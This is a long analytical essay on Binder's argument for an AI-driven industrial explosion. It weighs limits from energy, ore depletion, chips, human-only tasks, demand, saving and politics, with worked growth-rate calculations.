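With today's fuels, the growth rate is 0.79. If oil and gas needed five times as much capital, it would fall to 0.58, which is still higher than with solar and batteries. The table's nuclear figure is too high for a fast-growing economy because it leaves out the years it takes to build reactors. The growth rate with wind is high, but Binder thinks there are too few good sites to power a much larger economy.

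These results weaken Binder's headline estimate of 1.2 years at emergency hours. To account for the cost of replacing fossil fuels, that estimate only doubles the capital needed for mining, oil and gas, which lowers growth from 0.79 to 0.70. Building a grid of solar panels and batteries lowers it to 0.45 at 2030 costs. With the headline estimate's construction lags, growth falls to about 0.40, a doubling time of 1.7 years.

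Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* reaches a similar result by a different route. Binder asks how long each industry would take to produce enough of its own output to replace its capital, including what its suppliers need. An industry cannot grow faster than 1 divided by this payback time, even if everything else is free. With today's utility-scale solar farms, electricity generation has a payback time of 1.57 years:

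1 ÷ 1.57 = 0.64 a year

That is by far the longest payback of any industry in the calculation; machine tools, for example, take about a month. Once the model also includes the capital that other industries need, the whole economy grows at 0.48 a year and doubles in 1.4 years. With fossil fuels, it grows at 1.15 a year. This is higher than the 0.79 in Part 1, mainly because Binder has now removed equipment that factories need only for human workers. Engineers' estimates, which add up the energy in each component, put the payback of today's energy systems at around a year, so 1.57 years is plausible and perhaps a little high.

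### The cost of power at night

A reader of Part 1 objected that four hours of battery storage is far too little for reliable solar power. Binder agreed, added that batteries can be expensive, and pointed to Part 4, where he designs a cheaper storage system that nobody has built at scale.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters with current methods. Dividing 1 by the growth rate gives the number of years an economy needs, at its current output, to make as much new capital as it already has. At 2030 costs, that is 1.47 years for solar without storage and 2.22 years with four-hour batteries, so four hours of storage adds 0.75 years. If twelve hours added three times as much, the growth rate would be:

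1 ÷ (1.47 + 3 × 0.75) = 0.27 a year

Output would then double in 2.6 years, not counting construction lags. A real economy could grow faster by combining solar with wind and some gas, or by running its most power-hungry plants mainly in daylight, though a smelter that stands idle at night makes less metal for the same capital. With current technology, a doubling time of about two years seems more realistic than Binder's 1.2 years for an economy that runs mostly on solar power.

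An economy could use gas for its first doubling or two while it built solar farms, if it could get enough gas turbines and its government accepted the emissions.

### Why poorer ore needs more capital

Miners generally dig the richest deposits first. The ore grade is the share of metal in the rock, and it determines how much rock a mine has to dig up and crush for each tonne of metal. At a grade of 0.5 percent, a tonne of copper takes 200 tonnes of rock. At 0.25 percent, it takes 400. Binder therefore assumes that the capital needed per tonne rises as the grade falls:

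capital per tonne = today's capital per tonne × (today's grade ÷ new grade)

Binder's rule applies only to mining and concentrating the ore. Smelters receive concentrate of a standard quality, so their costs stay the same. He cites a 2015 study of 34 metals by Fizaine and Court, in which energy use per tonne, including smelting, rose more slowly than the rule predicts. Another study found that energy use for mining and milling alone rose faster than the rule predicts, because poorer ore also needs finer grinding.

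Copper is the most important test of whether minerals would run short, because industry uses so much of it and good ore is getting scarcer. The average ore contained about 2 percent copper in 1900 and contains 0.5 percent now. People have mined about 800 million tonnes of copper, and nearly all of it is still in use, so doubling everything made with copper would take another 800 million tonnes. In the next table, the amounts of new copper follow from that figure, and the other two columns are Binder's estimates.

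| Size of economy | New copper needed (million tonnes) | Grade of the poorest ore in use | Capital per tonne, compared with today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 800 | 0.37% | 1.4 times |
| 5 times | 3,200 | 0.25% | 2.0 times |
| 10 times | 7,200 | 0.15% | 3.3 times |

Copper reserves (known deposits worth mining at current prices) are 980 million tonnes, enough for the first row. Estimates of all copper resources, including undiscovered deposits, are 5 to 6 billion tonnes, enough for the second row but not the third. Binder accepts that his trend probably breaks down at ten times today's economy. Conventional processing works on ore with as little as about 0.2 percent copper. Below about 0.1 percent, the copper atoms sit inside the crystals of ordinary rock instead of forming separate mineral grains, and extracting them might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

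Independent studies that Binder cites support the general trend. Northey and colleagues found in 2014 that mines were already working ore close to the average grade of known resources, so most of the easy gains from choosing the best ore are gone. Calvo and colleagues found that grades at Chilean mines fell by 25 percent between 2003 and 2013, while energy use rose by 46 percent. Under Binder's rule, energy use per tonne would rise by about a third, though the 46 percent also depends on how much copper the mines produced. The evidence is thinner for a much larger economy. The best data on how much copper exists at each grade, from a 2008 study by Gerst, cover about 1.8 billion tonnes, barely half of what an economy five times as large would need.

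### Aluminium, magnets and the speed of mining

Industry could replace much of its copper with aluminium, which makes up about 8 percent of the Earth's crust. An aluminium wire needs 1.6 times the cross-sectional area to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much. Most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Motors and transformers wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times as large, which would be acceptable in most factories but awkward in a robot's arm.

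Aluminium smelting uses a lot of electricity, about 15 megawatt-hours per tonne. Replacing all 800 million tonnes of copper in the first doubling would take 400 million tonnes of aluminium:

400 million × 15 = 6 billion megawatt-hours

This is roughly a fifth of the electricity the world uses in a year. An economy that was doubling its power supply could manage that.

Some rarer metals look harder to supply than copper. The strongest motor magnets contain dysprosium, which occurs mixed with other rare-earth metals. A much larger economy would have to mine 50 to 100 tonnes of the mixture for each tonne of dysprosium, and throw away or store most of the rest. Binder estimates that the capital needed per tonne of dysprosium would quadruple in an economy five times as large. Magnets without rare earths exist, but a common type stores about a tenth as much energy, so robots would need heavier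 motors. He estimates that nickel would need 2.5 times as much capital per tonne. The floor of one part of the Pacific holds about twice as much nickel as all reserves on land, although nobody had mined it commercially by 2025.

Even large increases in these costs have little effect on growth. If mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc needed 20 times as much capital, the growth rate in Binder's model would fall only from 0.79 to 0.75. His more realistic figures are two to three times as much capital for these metals and about 1.5 times for iron, which together lower the growth rate by about 0.02. The effect is small because mining is only about 4 percent of the supply chain for new capital, and most of the metal is steel. Iron ore is plentiful, and even the worst ores are about half as rich as the best.

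Binder's results imply that mines for copper and the other three metals make up about a quarter of one percent of the economy's capital. With a share that small, the capital needed per tonne can rise a lot before it slows growth much, but not without limit. If the economy had to get these metals from ordinary rock, at 100 times today's capital per tonne, growth would fall to about 0.63 a year. At 1,000 times, it would fall to about 0.22, and doubling would take three years. The economy would therefore need substitutes after about three doublings.

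Mining would be a bigger problem at the start because current output is too low and a new mine takes four to five years to build. Mines now produce 23 million tonnes of copper a year, so they would take 35 years to supply 800 million tonnes. To supply it in six years, average output would have to be almost six times today's. The first doubling would need less copper than this because a lot of existing copper is in homes and other buildings that automated industry wouldn't copy. Even so, metal prices would probably rise sharply until new mines opened, giving manufacturers a strong reason to switch to aluminium early.

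### Is a small share of capital enough to rule out a chip shortage?

A reader commenting on Part 1 suggested that advanced chips could be the main limit on doubling industry every year. Binder, replying as djbinder, distinguished between growth from today's economy and growth in an economy already arranged to grow fast. He didn't see how chips could be the limit in the second case, because they are a small part of the capital that industry needs and chipmakers could offset long construction times by building more factories in advance. He also doubted that chips would delay the transition, but said he hadn't investigated this in detail and that a shortage might be hidden inside one of his broader industry categories.

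His point about construction times is right for steady growth. If chip factories were 1 percent of all capital and took three years to build, the delay would reduce a growth rate of 0.6 a year by only about 5 percent.

The reader answered that it was unclear whether a huge increase in spending could expand such a complex industry quickly enough. This is the weak point in Binder's argument, because chips' share of capital measures how much they cost, not how quickly more spending can produce more of them. A robot can't work without its controller, even if the controller costs only $50, so the number of working robots can't exceed the number of controllers.

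How soon a shortage would begin depends on how many chips automated industry could take from other users. Suppose it doubles every year and at first needs a tenth of the world's chips, while chip output grows by 30 percent a year. It needs all of them after t years, where:

2^t = 10 × 1.3^t

Industry could double about five times, over 5.3 years, before chips limited its growth. After that, it could grow only as fast as the chip supply, unless it could operate with fewer chips. The reader also thought chips might become the limit after the fourth doubling rather than during the first.

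### What chipmakers could buy in 2026

The 30 percent in this example matches the plans of ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. These print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Each weighs 180 tons and costs about $300 million, according to *why agi may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* that ASML had planned to raise its capacity by 30 percent in 2027 and possibly by another 30 percent in 2028. At 30 percent a year, its capacity would double in 2.6 years.

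ASML now expects this to be too little to meet demand in either year and is looking for ways to expand further, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). Some customers already want to place orders for 2030, according to Shilov's *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). Very strong demand has not yet produced anything close to annual doubling, though ASML's plans don't show how fast it could expand with unlimited robot workers and guaranteed buyers.

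Lithography is only one stage of chipmaking, and the IEA's 2026 reports also list shortages of memory and packaging. Shortages seem to move as companies fix them. *The AI Bullwhip*, a short blog post by the investor Tunguz, describes them moving from AI processors in 2023 to memory in 2024 and 2025, and then to ordinary processors and hard disks.

A chip shortage can also delay new chipmaking equipment, because the machines that make chips contain chips. During the shortage that began in 2021, a chipmaker quoted in Electronics-Related's *Supply Chain Games* received much of its new equipment many months late because its suppliers couldn't get semiconductors. Cheap parts caused delays too. Packaging substrates, the thin layers that connect a chip to its circuit board, had lead times of a year or more, according to Deloitte's *Semiconductor chip shortage*.

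In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt identify a shortage of skilled people as the main limit on chip manufacturing over the next decade, though they think a significant expansion is plausible even with human workers. Capable AI and robots would remove that shortage, but some delays would remain because engineers would still have to test real wafers to raise a new factory's yield, the share of chips that work.

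### How many chips would robots need?

The first doubling might need surprisingly few advanced chips. Binder's model has about 20 million robots at work in the fourth year. At Carlsmith's central estimate of the computing needed to match a brain, one server with eight AI chips can control 30 robots, and it uses about 12 kilowatts:

20 million ÷ 30 = 670,000 servers

670,000 × 12 kilowatts = 8 gigawatts

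Companies are already planning large AI projects that would use several times as much power, so a fraction of those projects could run all these robots, though AI doing office work would also need chips. The model has hundreds of millions of robots by the eighth year. Controlling 300 million of them would take 10 million servers and 120 gigawatts, and the supply of new chips would matter much more by then.

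These numbers depend heavily on the computing estimate. At the top of Carlsmith's range, each robot would need 100 times as much computing power, and the first 20 million would use 800 gigawatts. The supply of chips would then limit growth from the start. djbinder also says that computing costs 1,000 times higher could slow growth substantially, though he expects such costs to fall quickly.

Robots also need simpler chips for their motors and sensors. Chipmakers can produce many of these with older equipment that has more than one supplier. Another reader suggested that production of these chips would be much easier to expand than production that depends on EUV machines. Older equipment could also make AI chips if advanced ones ran short, but the substitutes would use more electricity for the same work.

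In Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder is more cautious than in his earlier reply. He writes that robots, vehicles and chips have long supply chains and might limit growth more than energy or raw materials do. At the central computing estimate, chips probably wouldn't prevent the first doubling or two. By the fourth or fifth, industry could be growing only as fast as its chip supply, which would double about every two and a half years at ASML's planned pace.

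## Could tasks left to humans, weak demand or politics keep growth slow?

Economists who expect slow growth from AI tend to argue that people will keep doing essential parts of the work, that buyers will lose interest in more goods, or that governments will refuse the new factories. They seldom blame shortages of copper or chips. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed nine objections, including versions of these three arguments, and estimated how likely each was to rule out explosive growth, which they defined as world output rising by more than 30 percent in a year. They gave five of the objections, including regulation and slow automation, a 10 to 33 percent chance each, and the other four a 1 to 10 percent chance each.

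Several unlikely obstacles can add up to a likely one. If five had a 20 percent chance each of preventing explosive growth, four had a 5 percent chance each, and all were independent, the chance of escaping every one would be:

0.8⁵ × 0.95⁴ = 0.27

Erdil and Besiroglu are more optimistic. They think explosive growth has about an even chance of happening this century if AI that can do most human work arrives in that time. They argue that the obstacles aren't independent, because AI that was good at overcoming one would probably be good at overcoming the others.

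The low forecasts that some economists published in 2024 did little to challenge this view. Cunningham (2025) points out that two of them, which put AI's effect at 0.06 and 1 percent a year, effectively assume that AI will not improve. Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) pose a more serious challenge in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They assume that machines improve quickly and still find that growth could stay slow for decades.

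### Weak links

A builder with unlimited roofing but no electrician can't finish a house. Jones and Tonetti think the whole economy works like this, so the tasks that machines can't do hold back everything else. They describe output with a standard formula for tasks that are poor replacements for one another:

output = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

Y₁ is the amount of the first task that gets done, Y₂ the amount of the second, and so on. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well more of one task can make up for too little of another. If σ is 0, more of one task can't make up for too little of another at all. If σ is 1 or more, unlimited work on one task would make output unlimited. Jones and Tonetti set σ to 0.3.

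The arithmetic is easiest with two tasks and σ at 0.5:

output = 1 ÷ (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂)

If Y₁ and Y₂ are both 2, output is 1. If machines then do 100 times as much of the first task while people do the same amount of the second, output rises only to 1.98. Adding more machines can't raise output above 2.

More generally, suppose machines do unlimited amounts of tasks that now account for a share s of all costs, and nothing else changes. Output then grows by this factor:

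gain = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti apply this to work that people could do remotely on a computer, which they value at a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, an unlimited free supply of this work would raise GDP by only 18 percent. If machines took over 95 percent of all tasks, output would be 3.6 times as high. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 5 percent, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year.

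History gives the argument some support. They estimate that the share of tasks done by machines in American private business rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023, yet growth stayed fairly steady. The estimate is rough because they asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks machines had taken over, a step they call "heroic".

If automation continues at its historical pace, growth in their model reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income in the model then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise concludes that growth won't speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

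So Jones and Tonetti don't deny that full automation would make growth explode, but they expect it to take a long time. Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* similarly argues that a forecast of slow growth is implicitly a forecast that full automation won't happen, which is "a claim about technology rather than economics".

Critics of the model say it makes automation too slow. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, notes that new ideas in the model improve machines across all tasks, whereas real companies would aim their research at the few tasks holding them back. The model also leaves out digital workers, whose numbers would grow as companies invested in them. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, predicts growth of at least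 30 percent a year by 2040, mainly because he or she expects automation sooner.

These replies are strong if human-level AI and capable robots arrive, because their arrival would break with the historical trend that Jones and Tonetti extend. Their formula can still show what would happen if automation stopped just short of completion.

The kind of task left to humans also matters. Jones and Tonetti's examples include caring for a confused patient at night, running a kindergarten class, playing professional sports and rewiring a renovated building. Only the rewiring resembles work that factories need. The other three could hold back GDP, because people would spend a growing share of their income on human services as goods became cheap, an effect economists call cost disease. But steel mills don't need those services to make more steel, so physical production could keep doubling.

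### Could freed workers do the remaining tasks?

Binder argues that even if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could all switch to it, so production could grow twentyfold before it needed more people. By then, he expects AI to have worked out how to do the last task too.

This seems to contradict Jones and Tonetti's figure of 3.6, but most of the difference comes from whether workers move. The gain formula leaves everyone in their old jobs, although workers do move between tasks in the full simulations. Erdil and Besiroglu give a version in which freed workers spread themselves across the remaining tasks. If f is the share of tasks left to people:

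gain = (1 ÷ f)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

The next table shows how large the economy could become under each formula, as a multiple of today's output, if machines could do unlimited amounts of the automated tasks.

| σ | 5% of tasks left, workers stay put | 5% left, workers move | 25% left, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 3.6 | 72 | 7.2 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 400 | 16 |

Binder's twentyfold rise is the result for σ = 0. In his input-output tables, too, every industry needs its inputs in fixed proportions. So he already assumes the strictest possible weak links, and he still gets fast growth because he replaces all the workers.

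The twentyfold figure also assumes that every freed worker can do the remaining jobs as well as the people already in them. If only half could, the limit would be about tenfold:

(5 + 0.5 × 95) ÷ 5 = 10.5

If a tenth could, it would be 2.9. Moving is also harder than it sounds, because the jobs left to people would have to be done on site. Human-level AI could do any job that a person could do remotely through a machine. That would leave people with work such as fine assembly and repair, for which robot hands are least ready. An accountant in Chicago whose job was automated would have to move to the mine or the factory.

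Training also takes time. Suppose 5 percent of workers do jobs that machines can't, each job takes four years to learn, and industry doubles every year. In four years, industry would be 16 times larger and need 80 percent of the workforce in those jobs, so another 75 percent would have to be in training now. If industry doubled every three years, less than 8 percent would have to be. AI instruction on the job might make training much shorter, and wages for those jobs would rise sharply, encouraging people to retrain and move.

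Even the lower limits would allow a lot of growth. If the first doubling took six years and later ones took 1.7 years each, as in the estimate for an economy that runs on solar power and batteries, industry would reach 2.9 times its present size after about seven years and 20 times after about 12. The last tasks could be automated during that time. Binder's reply is persuasive for tasks that are merely difficult for robots, but weaker for tasks that the law reserves for people, because engineering alone could not automate those.

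### What happened when AI sped up programming

Software is the best current test of weak links, because AI has already taken over much of one stage of the work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, so that few in the comparison group already used the new tools.

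Developers using all three generations of tools wrote far more code, but the gain shrank at each later stage:

| Measure of output | Increase after adopting all the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | about 17-fold |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases of finished software | 30% |

People still had to review the changes and decide what to release. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it, close to the value Jones and Tonetti use for the economy. At that value, automating 95 percent of tasks would raise output 2.7-fold if workers stayed at their current tasks, or 54-fold if they all moved to the tasks that weren't automated.

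The study is good evidence that partial automation raises output less than hoped. But it can't show what happens when AI does every stage. The gain in releases also grew as the tools improved, from 10 percent with the earliest tools to 30 percent with all three generations. Demirer and colleagues warn that their figures may not apply outside software. Still, a factory would have the same problem if robots made parts several times faster while people inspected every one.

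Companies might keep people responsible for checking work even when AI could check it. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a future in which AI is too unreliable or hard to control for anyone to let it work unsupervised. If that left people with a quarter of all tasks, then under the strictest version of the formula, output would stop growing at four times today's level, or two doublings.

### Who would buy the output?

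Producing more doesn't guarantee more customers. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps rose across the four marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them.

Physical goods could have the same problem, especially if people lost their wages. Cunningham describes a forecast by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which GDP triples in 15 years, while wages rise a little and then collapse once machines do everything. Former workers couldn't pay for the extra goods they wanted, and the machines' owners might already have all the cars and refrigerators they wanted. In *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit on economic growth?*, an engineer notes that richer people spend more on things that are valuable for their weight, such as medical devices, and asks how anyone would use ten houses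 and airplanes. On this view, GDP could grow very fast without a similar rise in the tonnage of goods.

In the early years, most customers would be other companies. A steel mill would sell to machine makers, which would sell to builders of power stations and more steel mills. That could continue without any growth in household spending, but only while investors believed that someone would eventually want what the factories could make. If they stopped believing that, orders for machinery would collapse first.

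Binder argues that people's material wants are far from satisfied. Giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, even before counting new products. Tenfold growth is 3.3 doublings, so people would want enough goods to sustain the first few. But they might not have the money to buy them unless governments taxed the owners of automated companies and paid everyone else, or people received shares in those companies. Falling prices would help anyone who had some income. Governments could also buy the output themselves, as the United States did in the Second World War. Whether weak demand would limit growth therefore seems to depend mainly on who owns the machines and what governments do about it.

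### Would people reinvest enough?

Binder's headline growth rates require people to reinvest everything. But someone who expects to be twice as rich in a few years has less reason to save today. Economists describe the balance with the Ramsey model, in which a planner chooses between consuming now and having more later:

growth rate = (maximum growth rate − ρ) ÷ θ

Here ρ measures impatience, including the chance that a disaster will destroy the savings, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. When someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them if θ is 1 and a quarter as much if θ is 2. *The AI Industrial Explosion* cites estimates of θ between about 1 and 2. In a survey of more than 200 economists, the most common answer was 1 and the average was 1.35.

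The first two rows of the table show Binder's results, which fit a θ of 1.5 and a ρ of 0.10 a year. The other two rows use the same values for slower economies.

| Case | If people reinvest everything | With ordinary saving |
|---|---|---|
| Plants run 168 hours a week | 0.95 (9 months) | 0.57 (1.2 years) |
| Emergency hours | 0.59 (1.2 years) | 0.32 (2.2 years) |
| Emergency hours, solar power and batteries | 0.40 (1.7 years) | 0.20 (3.5 years) |
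| Slow end of the range the data support | 0.23 (3 years) | 0.09 (8 years) |

Ordinary saving can therefore more than double the doubling time, and it lengthens it most where growth is already slow. In the last row, reinvesting returns only 23 percent a year, and impatience offsets almost half of that. If ρ were 0.02 instead of 0.10, output would double in about five years.

"Ordinary" here describes people's preferences, not how much they save today. In the second row, people put more than half of the economy's net output into growth, far more than Americans do now. The model predicts this jump because new machines would earn such high returns. That is plausible, but the estimates of θ come from economies with much lower returns, so nobody has tested whether people would save so much more.

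There are partial precedents for fast growth and for redirecting much of an economy's output. According to figures cited in *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*, South Korea's stock of physical capital grew by about 13 percent a year at its fastest, a rate that would double it in under six years. China's electricity output grew by about 14 percent a year from 2004 to 2007. The United States devoted 40 percent of its output to the war in 1944, though most of that went on weapons and soldiers.

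Binder expects rivalry to push saving above the level that people would choose in isolation. Suppose two countries start at the same size and could each grow at 0.80 a year by reinvesting everything. If one does so and the other reinvests half, the first will produce about twice as much after two years:

exp(0.80 × 2) ÷ exp(0.40 × 2) = 2.2

Competition between companies would probably raise investment. A company that paid out its profits might lose its market to one that built more factories, and an owner who wants to spend more can sell shares to someone who wants to save. Competition between countries could speed up industrial growth or slow it. A country afraid of its rival might feel forced to match it, but it might also build tanks instead of machine tools. An arms race would speed up industry most if both sides expected a war to be several years away.

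### Slow organisations and local refusal

Even if machines are cheap and investors are willing, growth might still have to wait for institutions to change. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI will transform society and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they argue that people and organisations will determine how fast its effects occur. Their examples include resistance to self-driving cars, which they describe as safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. AI may also speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years.

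Heavy industry would face more of this resistance than software does. Land is plentiful. Erdil and Besiroglu note that people have built on only about 1.5 million of the world's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. But every site has neighbours, who would get the noise, pollution and power lines while most of the profits went elsewhere. Licensing alone can take years, as it did for the Vogtle reactor. A doubling economy would need more approvals each year than the year before, and if officials had to grant each one personally, they would slow growth.

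People would also have reasons to object to the whole project, since they could lose their wages and, with them, much of their political power. Binder warns that governments have had to listen to citizens partly because they needed taxpayers and soldiers, and that full automation could leave every state as independent of its people as one that lives on oil revenue. Voters who expected this might try to stop it while they still could.

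Binder replies that slow adoption can delay an industrial explosion but not prevent it. He thinks AI workers would fit into companies more like newly hired skilled staff than like a new kind of machine, and he notes that people took up generative AI faster than personal computers or the internet. In the podcast discussion *AI in 2040*, one of two Epoch AI researchers similarly says that AI is spreading extraordinarily fast and that the expected obstacles haven't appeared so far.

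Fast adoption doesn't guarantee fast growth in output, though, as the study of programmers shows. Anyone with a phone can start using a chatbot in a minute, but a smelter needs a site, a permit and a grid connection. Binder also calls a few years of delay a rounding error compared with the uncertainty about whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable for guessing the date of an industrial explosion, but the wait after the AI arrives would be just as long.

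His argument is stronger for new companies than for old ones. An automated manufacturer could start with no staff, habits or management to change, and could take customers from firms that adapted slowly. It would still need permission to build, so local politics is a more lasting obstacle than slow management.

### Would one permissive country be enough?

Binder's main reply to the political objection is that everyone would have to refuse automated industry for politics to keep growth slow, and "someone would say yes." If one American state banned automated factories, investors would build in the next. If the United States refused and China didn't, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if both refused, they would have to stop every other country from importing or developing the robots and the AI.

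Erdil and Besiroglu compare limits on AI to Britain's bans on exporting textile machinery and other equipment and on the emigration of skilled workers. From the 1780s to the 1840s, people kept smuggling out machines and blueprints, and skilled workers kept leaving. The government eventually repealed the bans as futile. Erdil and Besiroglu expect limits on AI to work more like nuclear arms control, which has been imperfect, than like nuclear power regulation, because AI would bring both wealth and military strength. They also note that training an AI system of a given ability gets cheaper every year, so enforcing a ban would take more and more surveillance.

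The parallel is limited because Britain was trying to protect its lead while industrialising as fast as it could, whereas a modern agreement would restrain its own members too. Industry is also much harder to hide than a blueprint or a computer program. Thousands of new factories, mines and power stations would be easy to see in satellite images, and advanced chipmaking still depends on ASML's machines. Governments could probably detect an industrial explosion early, but stopping one in another country might take sanctions or force.

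The size of the permissive country also matters. Suppose again that the first doubling takes six years and later ones take 1.7. A country with a quarter of world output would match today's world output after two doublings, or about eight years. A country with 1 percent would need nearly seven doublings, or about 16 years, even if it could import all the equipment and materials it lacked. An agreement among the largest economies could therefore delay reaching that level by perhaps eight years, as long as they kept to it while a small rival caught up.

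Some large countries would also find it easier than others to approve rapid industrial growth. In the conversation between Davidson and MacAskill, Forethought raises the possibility that authoritarian states would have an advantage in an industrial explosion, and might win it even after losing the race to build human-level AI. They could more easily hold down consumption and override local objections. Democracies that feared this outcome might relax their own rules first.

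Competition is a good reason to doubt that restraint would last forever, but it doesn't show how long restraint would last or how many countries would join. Binder's calculations are therefore of little help in estimating how likely an industrial explosion is, as the person who reposted Moorhouse's interview on the EA Forum remarked. Researchers' estimates vary widely. In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate in Asterisk, Tamay Besiroglu gave explosive growth a 65 percent chance once AI could do the vast majority of human tasks, while the economist Matt Clancy gave it 10 to 20 percent.

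## Could growth speed up further without AI better than people?

The growth rates so far assume that robots would use much the same buildings, machines and materials as today's factories. Binder expects this to change within a few doublings, because by then AI minds would vastly outnumber human ones and would develop better technology. Some faster methods need no invention because industry already uses them or once did. Others need ordinary engineering, and a few depend on unproven technology.

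### Methods that already exist

Later in his series, Binder looks for ways to speed up growth without new technology. He starts from a growth rate of 0.68 a year, his figure for plants that run emergency hours and are built as fast as any on record.

| Production methods | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Today's methods, with robots doing the work | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Without buildings and services that only people need | 0.88 | 9 months |
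| Also with best practice, shorter-lived equipment and more labour in place of machinery | 1.28–1.41 | 6 to 6.5 months |
| As above, but choosing among actual methods from 1947 to 2017 | 1.69–1.84 | 4.5 to 5 months |

The second row removes offices, staff lunches and payroll systems. Factories and vehicles would remain but would not need locker rooms, car parks or driver's cabs. Binder guesses that leaving these out would cut the cost of factories and vehicles by 10 percent. He is more confident about this change than about the others, and it requires only the robots the argument already assumes.

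Bringing every plant up to best practice would help only modestly. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets roughly 50 percent more output from the same inputs than the average plant. Binder attributes only about a third of this gap to things AI could supply, such as good management and skilled staff, and the rest to pricing, location and errors in the data. Closing a third of the gap would raise output by about 12 percent, and he assumes that half of this gain would come from saving labour, which would already be cheap. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that better management could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, which looks far too high given these figures.

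Shorter-lived equipment could matter more. The yearly cost of owning a building or machine is roughly:

yearly cost = price × (return on other investments + depreciation rate)

Suppose a sturdy factory building costs $1 million and loses 2 percent of its value a year, while a flimsy one costs $700,000 and loses 10 percent.

| | Yearly cost if other investments return 5% | Yearly cost if they return 60% |
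|---|---|---|
| Sturdy building | $70,000 | $620,000 |
| Flimsy building | $105,000 | $490,000 |

The sturdy building is the better choice today, but the flimsy one would be better if the economy grew 60 percent a year.

Nobody has measured how far manufacturers could take this. The upper figures in the last two rows of the first table rely on engineering guesses by Anthropic's AI model Claude about the limits for each type of building and machine. Claude listed the main components and judged which could be lighter or less durable. Binder thinks the total is more reliable than the individual guesses, because physical requirements fix the size of many components. For example, a foundation has to carry its load however briefly the factory stands. But if Claude was generally too optimistic, the errors wouldn't cancel out. With Binder's more cautious assumption about durability, growth is 1.28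 instead of 1.41.

Cheap labour would also change how factories work. Binder estimates that robots and computers could replace a worker for about 8 percent of the worker's wage, so many factories could save money by replacing some of their specialised machinery with robots. He calculates that half of all industries would cut the other capital they need per unit of output by more than half. He warns against taking this result too seriously, because economists estimated how readily companies swap machines for labour by studying small changes in wages, and here the cost of labour would fall by more than 90 percent.

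### Going back to 1947

Old production methods provide a partial check on that estimate. American companies have spent decades replacing workers with machinery, which raised output per worker but increased the capital needed per unit of output. Binder finds that the maximum growth rate with free labour has more than halved since 1947. If robots were cheap, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers could be a better investment than a modern one with five, because it uses less machinery per ton of steel.

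Binder's program picks the cheapest way to make each product from the input-output tables of 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. Only 97 of the 398 categories are similar enough to compare. Choosing a method also means using other methods from the same year, so a 1972 aluminium smelter has to use 1972 construction firms and lawyers. Robots and computers always come from the 2017 economy. The program mostly uses the oldest tables for heavy industrial goods and the 1987 table for machinery.

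The best-supported result uses only products that Binder can compare in physical units, such as tons of metal or kilowatt-hours of electricity. Also removing offices and other things people need gives a growth rate of 1.12 a year, or a doubling time of about seven months. The higher figures in the table add products that have changed more since 1947, some of which he can compare only by inflation-adjusted value.

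Even the figure of 1.12 may be too high. American companies invested little during the Depression, so the 1947 tables probably understate the cost of new plants even more than the 2017 tables do. Binder also assumes that running emergency hours would have raised factories' output by as much in every year as in 2017, but factories in the post-war boom may already have been busier. Labour-heavy methods would also require more of the general manual work that robots are worst at.

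Energy is a more serious limit. Binder hasn't recalculated the effects of resource depletion for these methods, and the rates in the table assume that industry keeps burning fossil fuels. With today's solar farms, the power supply alone would still limit growth to 0.64 a year. Cheaper and shorter-lived solar equipment would raise that limit. Without such equipment, an economy that gave up fossil fuels would get little of the extra speed.

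### Getting better with practice

Growth could also accelerate as manufacturers learned to make things more cheaply. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the robots' growth rate doubles. If it takes three doublings, and those take a year each, the next doubling would take about six months.

| Doublings | Time for each | Total time elapsed | Size compared with the start |
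|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 1 year | 3 years | 8 times |
| 4 to 6 | 6 months | 4.5 years | 64 times |
| 7 to 9 | 3 months | 5.25 years | 512 times |
| 10 to 12 | 6 weeks | 5.6 years | 4,096 times |

Each row takes half as long as the one before, so the total time is:

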